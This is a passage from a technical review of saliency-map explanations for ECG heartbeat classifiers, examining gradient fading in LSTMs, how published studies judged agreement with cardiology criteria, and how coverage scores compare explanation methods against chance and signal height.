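The middle block gives the clearest evidence against the standard LSTM's map. The LSTM classified 98.6% of the examples correctly, so it must have used the block, but the map's overlap with the block was 0.000. The early block doesn't support the same conclusion, because the LSTM's accuracy of 53.4% is close to guessing between two classes, and it had learned almost nothing that a map could have shown. The max-pooled LSTM is better evidence that a map can miss early information, because it was 99.9% accurate and its map still had an overlap of only 0.002.

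The overlap formula compares saliency values with the size of the signal at each point, so a map with small values in the right place scores lower than it would on a measure of location alone. Even the best network in the table reached an overlap of only 0.124. Ismail and colleagues also measured the distance between each map and an ideal one. By their formula, a blank map has a distance of 1. The standard LSTM's map had a distance of 1.003 for the middle block, so it was no closer to the ideal than a blank map.

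An LSTM can use information whose gradient has nearly disappeared. One possible reason is redundancy, since the block contains many informative values whose tiny effects can add up. Another is that an early signal may push a unit's memory so far in one direction that small changes no longer matter, as in the example of the very wide QRS complex.

They also tested real brain scans from people who performed a task and then rested. Networks trained only on the rest periods performed at chance, so those periods held no usable information about the task. Yet more than 70% of the top 10% of features on the standard LSTM's map came from the rest periods. Removing that top 10% lowered the standard LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the features highlighted for the network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6%. The other network's map therefore identified the features the standard LSTM relied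 on better than the LSTM's own map did.

### Other architectures and other methods

A year later, the group asked whether the problem was specific to LSTMs and plain gradients. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) compared ten saliency methods, including integrated gradients and occlusion, on an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, which relates all positions through attention. They generated 70 artificial datasets of 50 features over 50 steps and reported only models with an accuracy above 95%. To test a saliency map, they replaced the values it highlighted with new noise from the original distribution, which avoids giving the network unfamiliar inputs.

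For the LSTM, removing the highlighted values lowered accuracy no more clearly than removing values at random, whichever method produced the map. The architecture affected map quality more than the saliency method did. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) reports averages for six gradient-based methods on ten of these datasets. Precision here is the share of high saliency that falls on informative values, and a random map has a difference of zero.

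| Architecture | Precision compared with a random map |
|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 to −0.083 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | +0.040 to +0.214 |
| Temporal convolutional network | +0.088 to +0.263 |
| Transformer | −0.054 to +0.069 |

The same 2021 paper tested a training procedure meant to fix the problem. The procedure replaces low-gradient inputs with random values and penalises the network if its output changes. In a repeat of the block experiment, this removed the LSTM's bias towards late steps, but on the ten datasets the LSTM's precision stayed below random for all six methods.

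These results may be too pessimistic for a single-lead ECG. In the 2020 benchmark, the maps often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature at those steps. A single-lead beat has only one feature per step, so this error cannot occur. The researchers got fairly accurate maps when they rearranged their data into a single channel, but they showed this only for the convolutional network.

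In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) supply some of the missing evidence for LSTMs by comparing saliency maps with regions known or designated to be important. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Dynamask is a learned-mask method that also penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring steps.

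| Data | Integrated gradients: LSTM | Integrated gradients: convolutional | Dynamask: LSTM | Dynamask: convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 1 channel, 50 steps | 0.928 | 0.991 | 0.229 | 0.257 |
| Artificial, 4 channels, 200 steps | 0.237 | 0.598 | 0.284 | 0.455 |
| ECG, 1 lead, 360 steps | 0.504 | 0.495 | 0.373 | 0.460 |

With one channel, integrated gradients worked almost as well on the LSTM as on the convolutional network, and slightly better on the ECG data. With four channels and 200 steps, it did far worse on the LSTM. This suggests that gradient maps of a single-lead LSTM may have some value. The ECG figures need more caution than the others because the informative part of a real heartbeat was not inserted by design. They measure agreement with a reference, which can differ from what the network used.

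Dynamask's low scores are also some evidence against van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's preference for learned masks, but the two mask methods differ in detail, and the studies used different measures. Zheng and colleagues scored explanations by location, while the earlier comparison scored them by the fall in the class score. However, *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) reports that masking methods now dominate the explanation of time-series models, and that learned masks have been more successful than adaptations of general-purpose methods such as SHAP.

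### Transformers and state-space models

A transformer should be less prone to fading. Attention creates a direct path from each input position to the output, so a gradient need not pass through every time step (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). But Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, found a similar pattern when they applied 14 explanation methods to a transformer that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care. The gradient-based and SHAP-based maps gave most weight to the current time step and almost none to earlier ones.

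Yadav and Subbian treat this as a flaw in the methods and recommend learned masks. Their evidence is limited because they show maps for only two patients and have no known correct map to compare them with. When a patient is already in failure, the model may rely most on the current measurements to predict it. Their finding that maps changed greatly between two steps five minutes apart is harder to explain this way.

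State-space models, such as Mamba, are closer to recurrent networks. They update a hidden state at every step, roughly by multiplying the old state by a matrix and adding a term for the new input. A gradient from the last step back to an early one therefore contains a product of these matrices, much like the product of forget gates. *X-VMamba* (2025), on image models of this type, warns that such gradients can explode or vanish and that explanations can vary greatly between runs. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that few studies have thoroughly examined explanation methods for Mamba.

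Models of this kind do not always favour late inputs. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) tested how seven language models respond to repeated tokens at different positions. Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, favoured early positions and Mistral, a transformer, favoured late ones, but the preference did not differ consistently between the two architectures. These tests measured predictions rather than saliency maps, but they show that researchers need to check position effects for each model.

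### Where the beat sits in the window

Because gradients fade, a heartbeat classifier's saliency depends partly on where the beat sits in the window. The table shows how much of a gradient remains over the steps between the R peak and the end of a 216-step window if every forget gate has the same value.

| Position of the R peak | Steps remaining | Gate 0.95 | Gate 0.99 | Gate 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
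| Step 72 | 144 | 0.06% | 24% | 87% |
| Step 108 | 108 | 0.4% | 34% | 90% |
| Step 180 | 36 | 16% | 70% | 96% |

In a real LSTM, gate values differ between units and change at every step, so these figures only illustrate the possible range. Researchers can record the actual values while the LSTM processes a beat.

Suppose the R peak is at step 72 and the T wave peaks 280 ms later, or about 100 steps. With gates of 0.95, the gradient at the R peak shrinks to about 0.6% of the gradient at the T wave, other things being equal. After rescaling, the map shows a bright T wave and an almost blank QRS complex. The map looks wrong against the RBBB criteria even if the LSTM classified the beat by its QRS complex. If the criterion concerned the ST segment or the T wave, the same fading would make the map match it even if the LSTM had not used that part of the beat.

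If the window instead ends 100 ms after the R peak, the peak is at step 180. The T wave falls outside the window, and the P wave is further from the end than the QRS complex, so fading reduces saliency more for the P wave than for the QRS complex. The map then agrees better with the RBBB criteria, although the criteria and the patient's heart have not changed.

Zero-padding can have a similar effect. *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* used an input of 430 steps per lead. If a beat fills the first 300 steps and zeros fill the rest, the gradient has to pass back through 130 steps of padding before it reaches the end of the beat. Gates of 0.95 would reduce it to 0.13% of its original size over those steps.

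Researchers can test whether fading affects the map by training the same LSTM on windows that place the R peak at different steps, as Ismail and colleagues did when they varied the position of their blocks. If the bright part of the map moves with the QRS complex, fading probably doesn't determine its position. If it stays near the end of the window, a match or mismatch with the criteria may reflect how the researchers cut the beats.

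## Studies that reported agreement, and how they checked it

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby cut every beat in the same way, so their results cannot show whether the bright part of a map would have moved with the QRS complex. Later studies covered more heart rhythms, used other networks and reported percentages for each part of the beat. For each study, it helps to ask what result the researchers would have counted as disagreement, because passing a check that no map could fail does not support a map.

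### Data and accuracy in the 2017 study

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby used 89,670 beats from 47 patients, with 33 patients for training, 5 for validation and 9 for testing. Splitting the data by patient prevents a network from scoring well by recognising patients it has already seen. Their LSTM was 80.3% accurate.

A classifier that always predicted "normal" would come close to that figure. *Explainable hybrid deep learning framework with Grad-CAM for heartbeat-level arrhythmia classification* (Sundaramoorthy and Karunanidhi, 2026) lists 74,920 normal, 7,244 RBBB, 7,012 paced and 7,123 PVC beats in the MIT-BIH data, so normal beats make up 77.8% of these four classes. The 2017 study used about 7% fewer beats, and the share of normal beats among its nine test patients may differ.

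The rule for accepting a split sets a rough upper limit on the share of normal beats in the test set. Each class in the test set had to contain at least 18% as many beats as the smallest class in the whole dataset. If that smallest class had about 7,000 beats, the three abnormal classes together contributed at least 3,780. Nine average patients have about 17,200 beats, so at most about 78% of the test beats were normal. The LSTM was therefore probably at least two percentage points more accurate than always answering "normal".

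Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby report no accuracy by class, so we can't tell how often the LSTM recognised an RBBB beat or a PVC. Its overall accuracy is also very close to the share of the largest class, so it is weak evidence that the LSTM uses the signs that define each condition. The test set also covered few patients with some conditions. Paced beats come from only four recordings, which had to be split among all three sets, so at most two test patients had them.

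### What the maps showed, class by class

The published comparison shows two beats per class. The learned mask and occlusion overlapped on most of them, but not on the paced beats.

| Class | What the maps highlighted | Sign that the researchers matched it to |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | QRS complex; in the mask, mainly the R peak and S wave | QRS complex |
| RBBB | Wide S wave; in the mask, also a bump before the R peak | Wide S wave and double R wave |
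| Paced | Pacing spike in the mask; the drop from R to S in occlusion | Pacing spike |
| PVC | R peak and S wave | S wave deep relative to the R peak, in some leads |

For RBBB, both techniques highlighted the S wave in both examples, which makes this the best match of the four.

The results for paced beats are less clear because the mask and occlusion techniques highlighted different features when applied to the same LSTM, and only the mask highlighted the spike. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby concluded from the mask that the LSTM had learned to identify the spike, but they could equally have taken the occlusion map as evidence that it had not. They preferred the mask partly because its maps were easier to interpret, so the fit with cardiology may have influenced which map they believed.

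For PVCs, they counted the highlighted S wave as a match because a deep S wave is relevant in some leads, although they could not establish that the classifier relied on QRS duration, the main clinical sign. They also counted faint highlighting of the Q wave in normal beats as agreement, since cardiologists find the Q wave less helpful in practice.

They consulted the cardiologist to help identify highlighted features "that align with medical theory". They were looking for matches and stated no rule for mismatches. The check could have failed, because a mask confined to a flat part of the beat would have been hard to explain. But almost any pattern within the QRS complex could have passed, since the R peak, the S wave, their ratio and a missing Q wave all had a clinical interpretation.

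Their examples were better chosen than those in some later work. They included a misclassified normal beat and suggested that it was misclassified because it came from a different lead and had a low R peak. They also looked at a large part of the dataset and found the highlighted regions consistent within each class, but they don't say how many beats they inspected or how many were exceptions.

### The numerical test

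To compare the techniques over the whole test set, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby chose a threshold α between 0 and 1, deleted every point whose saliency exceeded it, and measured how far the score of the correct class fell. They scaled the fall to discourage large deletions:

adjusted fall = fall in class score × (T − M) / T

Here M is the number of deleted points and T is the total number of points. Suppose deleting the 36 of 216 points selected by one map lowers the score by 4, while deleting the 108 points selected by another lowers it by 6. The adjusted falls are 3.3 and 3.0, so the first map ranks higher.

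The learned mask clearly performed best, helped by having been trained to lower the same score used in the test. The researchers also chose the settings for every technique by looking at the maps. They tried seven occlusion widths from 2 to 50 measurements and three kinds of replacement value, and kept the settings whose maps looked most informative. Choosing settings this way can favour maps that look clinically sensible before the numerical test begins.

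They put particular weight on the result at α = 0.9, where deleting what the mask highlighted still lowered the score greatly, and took this to mean that the most salient features were truly important. Part of the mask's advantage over occlusion may come from the shape of the maps. They designed the mask to be nearly binary, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes few points from it. Occlusion produces sloping peaks, so it can lose many more. If the score depends on a single measurement and the occlusion window is 25 points wide, 25 points exceed half the maximum but only 5 exceed 90% of it. At 0.9, the deletion based on the mask can therefore be much longer than the one based on occlusion.

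The researchers state that the test doesn't measure whether the deleted regions are clinically relevant. A map that highlighted noise could score well if the LSTM relied on noise. The test is therefore useful for checking whether a map shows what the LSTM relies on, but a good result doesn't support the claim that the highlighted features fit medical theory.

### Eight rhythms in two-second windows

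Vijayarangan, Murugesan and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks for Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, objected that a single beat cannot show rhythm abnormalities. They used windows extending one second either side of an R peak, which usually include neighbouring beats. Their classifier combined a convolutional network with an LSTM and reached 97% accuracy on eight classes from three databases.

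The maps come from two other networks. For the convolutional map, the researchers built a smaller version with 4 residual units (blocks of convolutional layers) instead of 15. For the other map, they connected the LSTM to the final layers without the convolutional part. They report no accuracy for either network, so the 97% doesn't show that these networks were accurate.

The LSTM also differs from the one in the 2017 study. It processes the 720-measurement window in 10 steps of 72 measurements each, so fading over hundreds of steps is less of a concern. The convolutional map has 48 values for the whole window, or one every 42 ms.

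| Rhythm | LSTM map | Convolutional map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | P wave, QRS complex and T wave | Mainly the QRS complex |
| PVC | The abnormal beat | Neighbouring beats |
| Premature atrial contraction (early beat from the atria) | The final beat | Around the R peaks |
| Atrial fibrillation (disorganised atrial activity) | Fibrillation waves | R peak, then fibrillation waves |
| Supraventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from above the ventricles) | ST segment | QRS complex |
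| Sinus bradycardia (slow but otherwise normal rhythm) | R peak | R peak |
| LBBB | Inverted ST segment and long R and S waves | The same |
| RBBB | Second R peak | Second R peak |

Vijayarangan and colleagues concluded that the saliency maps agree with the clinical literature. The results for the two bundle branch blocks support this best, because both networks highlighted recognised signs. For PVC and supraventricular tachycardia, the two networks' maps differed, and the researchers cited no criterion that either map met.

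Both PVC maps could be defended, because the abnormal beat has an unusual shape and its neighbours are needed to tell that it came early. When a condition has several signs, researchers who consult the literature after seeing the maps can find support for maps that contradict each other. The two networks may have learned different signs, but a match with the literature cannot establish that either of them did.

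For bradycardia, both maps highlighted the only R peak in the window, and the researchers likened this to standard medical practice. However, a normal beat would also have an R peak. A heart rate below 60 beats a minute puts R peaks more than a second apart, so a window reaching one second either side of a peak contains no other peak. The sign of a slow rate in this window is therefore the absence of neighbouring beats.

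They considered only inputs that the networks classified correctly with the highest confidence. Such inputs are likely to be clean and typical, with the expected signs easy to see. Inputs that the networks misclassified or classified with low confidence would have revealed more about shortcuts, and their maps might have looked quite different.

The data offered at least one possible shortcut, because a network could partly separate the classes by the characteristics of the recording equipment. All the bradycardia windows and about 99% of those with atrial fibrillation or supraventricular tachycardia came from one database, all the bundle branch block windows from another, and 86% of the normal windows from the third. Vijayarangan and colleagues mention no patient-wise split either. They trained on 3,200 windows from each class, which left only 87 windows of supraventricular tachycardia for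 testing.

### A mask equation that rewards deleting everything

For the LSTM maps, Vijayarangan and colleagues adopted the learned mask from the 2017 study, but the formula they printed differs in one term. With mask m, signal x and replacement value k, the two versions are:

- 2017: masked signal = m × x + k × (1 − m)
- 2020: masked signal = (1 − m) × x + k × (1 − m)

In the original study, m = 1 keeps a point, but in the printed version it sets the point to zero. Both studies define the size penalty as the sum of 1 − m. Under the printed version, a mask made entirely of ones would therefore erase the whole recording with no size or smoothness penalty, and would probably lower the class score as well. Leaving the signal intact, with m = 0 everywhere, would incur the maximum size penalty of 720.

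This is probably a misprint, because elsewhere they describe the network's input as the product of the signal and the mask, which is what the original formula gives when k = 0.

Correcting the formula leaves another problem. They gave the size penalty a weight of 1 and used a softmax probability as the class score, which cannot fall by more than 1. If the penalty is a sum over points, as printed, deleting a single point completely adds as much penalty as the largest possible drop in the score could offset, so the best mask would delete almost nothing. Averaging the penalty over the points would avoid this, but they don't mention doing so. They also started the mask at 0, although van der Westhuizen and Lasenby had tried 0, 0.5 and 1 and found that 1 clearly worked best.

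The published maps show structure, so the code presumably implemented something more sensible than the printed objective. Without knowing what, readers can't tell exactly what the highlighted regions measure. The convolutional maps use a different method and are unaffected.

### Percentages for each part of the beat

Two studies from 2026 report numbers instead of visual descriptions. In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on MIT-BIH beats and explained its predictions with integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which weights a convolutional layer's feature maps by their gradients. They report that 61.4% of the importance fell on the QRS complex, 19.7% on the P wave, 14.2% on the T wave and 4.7% on the baseline.

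They write that these shares "align precisely with cardiologist reading patterns", but they report no measurement of how cardiologists divide their attention, so there is no figure to compare the 61.4% with. It is unclear whether 40% or 80% would have counted as disagreement.

Their comparison with a random map is also questionable, because they assign 25% to each of the four regions regardless of its length. By their own typical durations, the QRS complex fills about 15–23% of the window and the P wave about 19–23%. An evenly spread map would therefore give about the same P-wave share as they report, but a much lower QRS share.

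The T-wave figure has a different problem, because the input window usually cuts off part of the T wave. The window ends 261 ms after the R peak. With their typical QT interval of 360–440 ms and an R peak near the middle of the QRS complex, the T wave ends about 300–400 ms after the peak. A low share is therefore weak evidence of how much a complete T wave would matter.

The average also mixes beats with different criteria. The network has five broad classes, and its "normal" class includes left and right bundle branch blocks (LBBB and RBBB). The network therefore never has to distinguish RBBB beats from normal ones, although QRS width is essential to diagnosing RBBB. It also receives four measurements of the intervals between beats through a separate branch, and a map drawn over the trace cannot show how much the network relies on them.

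Fatima and colleagues went further than most by testing whether the highlighted points affected the network:

| Test | Their maps | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence after deleting the top 20% of points | 42.6% | 12.4% for random maps |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.48 for random maps |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.89 | 0.51 for random maps |
| Rank correlation with maps from a network with randomised weights | 0.18 | 1.00 for identical maps |

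The deletion and insertion scores summarise how confidence changes as points are removed or restored in order of importance. Restoring the top 30% of points brought back 91.3% of the original confidence.

Deleting the highlighted points affected the network's output more than deleting random ones, and the maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's weights. These results are better grounds for trusting the maps than their resemblance to clinical practice. But random deletion is a weak comparison. A fifth of the window is about 37 measurements, roughly the length of a QRS complex. Deleting the highlighted points can remove most of that complex, whereas deleting 37 scattered points leaves most of it intact. Deleting a continuous stretch elsewhere in the beat would be a fairer comparison.

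The researchers don't report what share of the randomised network's map fell on the QRS complex, which is the number most relevant to expert agreement. If it was still around 60%, the original 61.4% would be weak evidence of what the network had learned, even though randomisation changed the map's detailed pattern.

The accuracy of 98.51% is also in some doubt. Fatima and colleagues describe a patient-wise split with 22 recordings for testing, nearly half the database, but their results table contains only 10,945 test beats, about a tenth of the beats in the database. If beats from the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets, the accuracy would overstate how well the network handles new patients.

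Sundaramoorthy and Karunanidhi say openly that they split their data by beat. They used convolutional layers followed by a gated recurrent unit, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but with two gates, and reached 99.69% accuracy on MIT-BIH. They applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and measured how much of each map fell around the QRS complex:

| Class | Share around the QRS complex |
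|---|---|
| Normal, including bundle branch blocks | 78.4% |
| Early beats from above the ventricles | 74.1% |
| Beats from the ventricles, mostly PVCs | 81.7% |
| Fusion beats | 69.5% |
| Unclassified, mostly paced beats | 72.8% |

The researchers interpret these shares as evidence that the network learned physiologically meaningful features. A cardiologist might predict the order of the first three classes, since QRS shape matters most for ventricular beats and least for early beats from above the ventricles. But the differences are small, and the researchers give no measure of spread. Almost three quarters of the map for early beats from the atria also fell around the QRS complex, although important signs of these beats lie in the P wave and the timing.

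They treat this concentration as agreement, but also welcome activity around the P and T waves as a sign that the network uses the whole beat. Because they accept both outcomes, only a map concentrated on the flat baseline would clearly have failed. They report no deletion test or comparison with a randomised network that could settle whether the shares reflect what the network learned.

### What researchers do with a mismatch

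In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, Beck and John (2025) judged that their classifier's saliency maps fitted clinical understanding for paced beats, LBBB and RBBB, but not consistently for PVCs or early atrial beats. The classifier was a convolutional network that labelled MIT-BIH beats in windows of 216 measurements. Their original design also included an LSTM, which they removed because it complicated the explanation methods they wanted to compare.

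They attributed both failures to the network. This is plausible for early atrial beats, because only 52% of the beats the network put in this class belonged there, and a single-beat window doesn't show the usual interval between beats. In some cases the map highlighted what looked like the remains of the previous beat, which could be an indirect sign that the next one came early.

The PVC result is harder to attribute to poor performance, because the network found 98% of the PVCs and 96% of its PVC labels were correct. Beck and John took a missing or inverted P wave as the diagnostic sign, so they counted a highlighted trough elsewhere as a mismatch. In their 2017 study, Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby had accepted a deep S wave as a sign of the same condition. If the highlighted trough was an S wave, they would have counted it as a match, so the verdict depends on which criterion the researchers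 choose.

They also assumed that the maps represented the network accurately, but a misleading map could produce the same mismatch. They add that, without validation by medical professionals, the links they draw to medical knowledge are only suggestive. The five clinicians they surveyed preferred saliency maps to examples of how the beat would look if it were normal, but this preference doesn't show that the maps are correct.

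Researchers can also interpret a mismatch with clinical criteria as a discovery. In *A deep learning approach identifies new ECG features*, Aufiero, Bleijendaal and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks to detect inherited long QT syndrome, a heart disease named after a lengthened QT interval. Their maps marked the QRS complex as most relevant, which nobody had previously reported for this condition. The network may have found a real sign of the disease, it may have used a shortcut, or the map may have been wrong. If researchers treat a match as confirmation and a mismatch as a new finding, no map can count as evidence against the method.

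That study was the only clear contradiction that Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues found when they reviewed 213 studies of heart data that used explanation methods (*A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, 2024). About 43% of the studies did not evaluate the explanations, and 37%, including the one by Vijayarangan and colleagues, compared them with earlier literature. Another 11% consulted experts and 11% used numerical tests, with a few studies using two approaches. Of the 23 that consulted experts, 11 reported full agreement and 12 partial agreement.

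Such a high rate of agreement could mean the explanations are usually good. Salih and colleagues suggest it could also arise because heart conditions often have several important factors, so two methods can give different explanations that both match earlier findings. They also warn that researchers may select only the literature that fits their results. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a saliency map that makes no clinical sense, which would raise the rate further.

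*Enhancing cardiac disease prediction with explainable bidirectional LSTM* (2025) describes a network that reads the ECG in both directions. An explanation method assigns importance to ECG features, the researchers use those values to annotate the ECG report, and a healthcare professional then validates each annotated report. This order matters because a professional who sees the annotation first can check whether it is reasonable, but may find it easier to accept a plausible feature than to notice a missing one.

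Researchers could make the check stricter by having cardiologists mark the relevant parts of each beat before anyone computes a map. They could also choose the explanation method, the beats to examine and the threshold for a match in advance. For early atrial beats, for example, they might require the P wave to receive a larger share of the map than it does in normal beats, and then report how many beats fail. A match would then be stronger evidence because the maps could have failed, but it would still show only that the maps agree with the criteria.

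## Scoring the match against chance and against signal height

Marking the criteria before computing any map stops researchers from choosing criteria that fit it. They still need to know how well a map with no information about the classifier would score. A random map can score well if the reference region is long, and a map that follows the height of the trace can score well if the region contains the tallest wave. Gumpfer and colleagues measured both effects alongside 13 explanation methods. Their four classifiers were convolutional, but neither map depends on a network, so researchers could compute the same two maps for the beats they give to an LSTM.

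### From many maps to one score

A single map cannot show whether its pattern comes from that beat, from the network or from the explanation method. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore combined maps from many PTB-XL recordings:

1. Two cardiologists set the start and end of each reference region on a standard beat of 500 steps. The team checked these boundaries against median beats from the test recordings.
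2. For each condition, the researchers selected the test recordings in which the network had correctly detected it, and computed a map for each one.
3. They cut two complete beats from each recording and stretched or compressed them to 500 steps.
4. They kept only positive relevance, meaning evidence for the condition, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and dropped values below 0.05.
5. They added up the relevance over all beats and leads and calculated the share inside the region.

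That share is the coverage:

coverage = positive relevance inside the region / all positive relevance × 100%

Coverage sums relevance over all beats before dividing, so beats with more total relevance count more. Suppose one beat has a total relevance of 20, with 18 inside the region, and another has a total of 5, with none inside. Coverage is 18/25, or 72%, while the average of the two beats' shares is 45%. Every map has a maximum of 1 after rescaling, so beats with broad maps tend to count more than beats with one sharp peak.

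A longer region catches more relevance by chance. To correct for this, the researchers also scored maps made of random noise and rescaled the result:

normalized coverage = (coverage − random coverage) / (100% − random coverage) × 100%

For atrioventricular block, one method had a coverage of 71.4%, and the random map had 34.0%. The method gained 37.4 points out of a possible 66.0, which gives a normalized coverage of 56.7%. A score below zero means the map avoids the region. The lowest possible score depends on the region. A map that misses it completely scores −52% for atrioventricular block and −62% for ischemia.

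The same correction helps interpret percentages from earlier studies. Fatima and colleagues reported 61.4% for the QRS complex, which corresponds to a normalized coverage of about 50–55% after accounting for how much of the window the complex filled.

Unless the random noise was spread unevenly over the beat, the regions must have been considerably wider than the parts they are named after. The coverage of evenly spread noise should equal the share of the beat that the region fills, and the random scores were 34.0% for the PR interval, 31.9% for the QRS complex and 38.1% for the ST segment. These parts do not overlap, yet the shares add up to 104%, before counting the T wave. In a beat of 800 ms, 38.1% is about 305 ms, while an ST segment typically lasts 80–120 ms. Wide regions make some sense here, because stretching every beat to 500 steps moves the boundaries from patient to patient. But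 relevance counted as lying "in the ST segment" may partly lie on a neighbouring wave.

### Signal height as a comparison

Random noise is easy to beat, since any method that responds to the shape of the trace will differ from it. The signal-height map is a more demanding comparison. It scores 42.3% on RBBB, which corresponds to 60.7% coverage before normalization.

Researchers can replace the random map in the formula with the height map. On RBBB, one gradient method scored 60.4% against chance. Its score falls to 32% against signal height, because its coverage of 73.1% is only 12.4 points above the height map's.

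Even this comparison is lenient, because only positive relevance counts and the height map scores nothing for downward waves. LBBB produces deep S waves in leads V1 and V2, which may be one reason the height map scored lower on LBBB (21.5%) than on RBBB. A height map based on absolute voltage would probably have been harder to beat.

A method can also beat the height map by exaggerating height. Suppose a QRS complex has a height of 1 over 40 steps, and the rest of the beat has a height of 0.2 over 100 steps. The height map has a coverage of 67%. Squaring every value raises this to 91%, although the squared map contains no more information about a network. On a QRS-based diagnosis, scoring below the height map is therefore a bad sign for a method, but scoring above it is only weak evidence in the method's favor.

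### Thirteen methods, four conditions

Gumpfer and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the four conditions. All the networks distinguished patients with the condition from those without it well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.93–0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Most of the methods build on the input gradient. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the recording, and VarGrad measures how much it varies between them. Integrated gradients, GradSHAP and DeepSHAP measure relevance relative to baseline signals. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. "× input" means multiplying by the voltage, and "SIGN" means using only its sign. The last column gives the average rank correlation between the size of the relevance and the size of the voltage, where 1 means they rise and fall together.

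| Map | AV block | Ischemia | RBBB | LBBB | Correlation with height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 56.7% | 41.5% | 80.9% | 63.7% | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad × SIGN | 37.7% | 22.9% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 0.03 |
| Gradient × SIGN | 47.7% | 22.8% | 60.4% | 50.5% | 0.08 |
| Gradient × input | 34.7% | 15.5% | 85.4% | 79.0% | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 31.0% | −2.9% | 12.3% | 27.8% | 0.02 |
| GradSHAP | 32.6% | −5.5% | 80.9% | 75.8% | 0.33 |
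| LRP-αβ | 60.8% | −6.9% | 44.5% | 93.3% | 0.43 |
| Gradient | 45.4% | −8.6% | 53.1% | 55.3% | 0.07 |
| VarGrad | 65.8% | 0.9% | −11.2% | 6.0% | −0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | −9.0% | −14.6% | 94.4% | 71.5% | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad × input | −7.6% | −33.4% | 81.6% | 81.8% | 0.65 |
| DeepSHAP | 36.9% | −37.7% | 86.9% | 90.6% | 0.32 |
| LRP-ε | 24.9% | −54.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% | 0.67 |
| *Signal height alone* | −33.1% | −4.8% | 42.3% | 21.5% | 1.00 |

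Nine of the 13 methods scored below chance on at least one condition, eight of them on ischemia. LRP-ε had the highest score on RBBB and the lowest on ischemia, where it came close to the minimum possible. Seven methods scored lower on ischemia than signal height alone did.

The ranking uses each method's worst score for any condition, because users choose a method once and then apply it to whatever condition a patient has. An average can hide poor performance on one condition. For example, DeepSHAP ranks sixth by its average score but second to last by its worst.

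When the recordings were resampled 1,000 times, the 95% interval for the top method's worst score ran from 40.0% to 43.1%. This interval measures how much the score depended on the choice of recordings, but not how much it would change if the networks were retrained, since each condition had only one network. Widening each region by 4% of the beat at both edges brought part of the QRS complex into the ST region, and several methods that follow signal height then rose above chance on every condition.

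### Why multiplying by the input favours tall waves

If the class score is equally sensitive to two points, gradient × input gives the point with ten times the voltage ten times the relevance. Points near zero voltage get almost none, even if the score is quite sensitive to them.

Suppose a network detects ischemia from a lowered ST segment. Lowering the segment further raises its ischemia score, so the gradient there is negative. The score also depends slightly on the R peak.

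| Point | Voltage | Gradient | Gradient × input | Gradient × SIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R peak | 1.5 mV | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Lowered ST segment | −0.1 mV | −2 | 0.2 | 2 |

The classifier's score is four times as sensitive to the ST segment as to the R peak, but gradient × input multiplies that sensitivity by the voltage, which gives the R peak almost four times as much relevance as the ST segment. SIGN multiplies by +1 or −1 instead of the voltage, which restores the original ratio.

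In a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives exactly what each voltage adds to the score compared with a voltage of zero. This is sensible if zero means that the feature is absent. On an ECG, however, a flat segment at zero volts can itself be evidence, for example of a normal beat, and this calculation gives it no relevance.

The problem first came up with images. Brocki (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, found that a method of this kind never highlighted dark areas, even when they were relevant to the class. Removing the multiplication by the input removed the bias. LRP can have the same bias. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP gives the same result as gradient × input if the network is piecewise linear, the calculation includes the bias terms, and ε, a small number that stabilises the division, approaches zero. Gumpfer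 and colleagues instead set ε to half a standard deviation, so the two methods need not agree in their study. On ischemia, the methods differed by almost 70 points.

Gradient × input also appears in van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's work on the LSTM, where a learned mask with a replacement value of zero starts to delete a point only once this product exceeds the size penalty. Occlusion with zeros similarly tends to favour tall waves. Gumpfer and colleagues tested neither technique, so the size of the bias in these LSTM maps is unknown, but it would favour the QRS complex that the cardiologist expected to see.

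### What the sign adds to a plain gradient

The plain gradient, which hardly correlates with signal height, scored −8.6% on ischemia, while gradient × SIGN scored 22.8%. Gradient × SIGN multiplies each gradient value by +1 or −1, which can change its sign but not its size, so the two maps have the same absolute values except at points of exactly zero volts.

The difference arises because the scoring counts only positive relevance. In the example above, the plain gradient at the lowered ST segment is −2, so the scoring discards it, although the network depends heavily on that point. With SIGN the value becomes +2 and counts. Part of SIGN's advantage over the plain gradient therefore comes from the choice to count only positive values.

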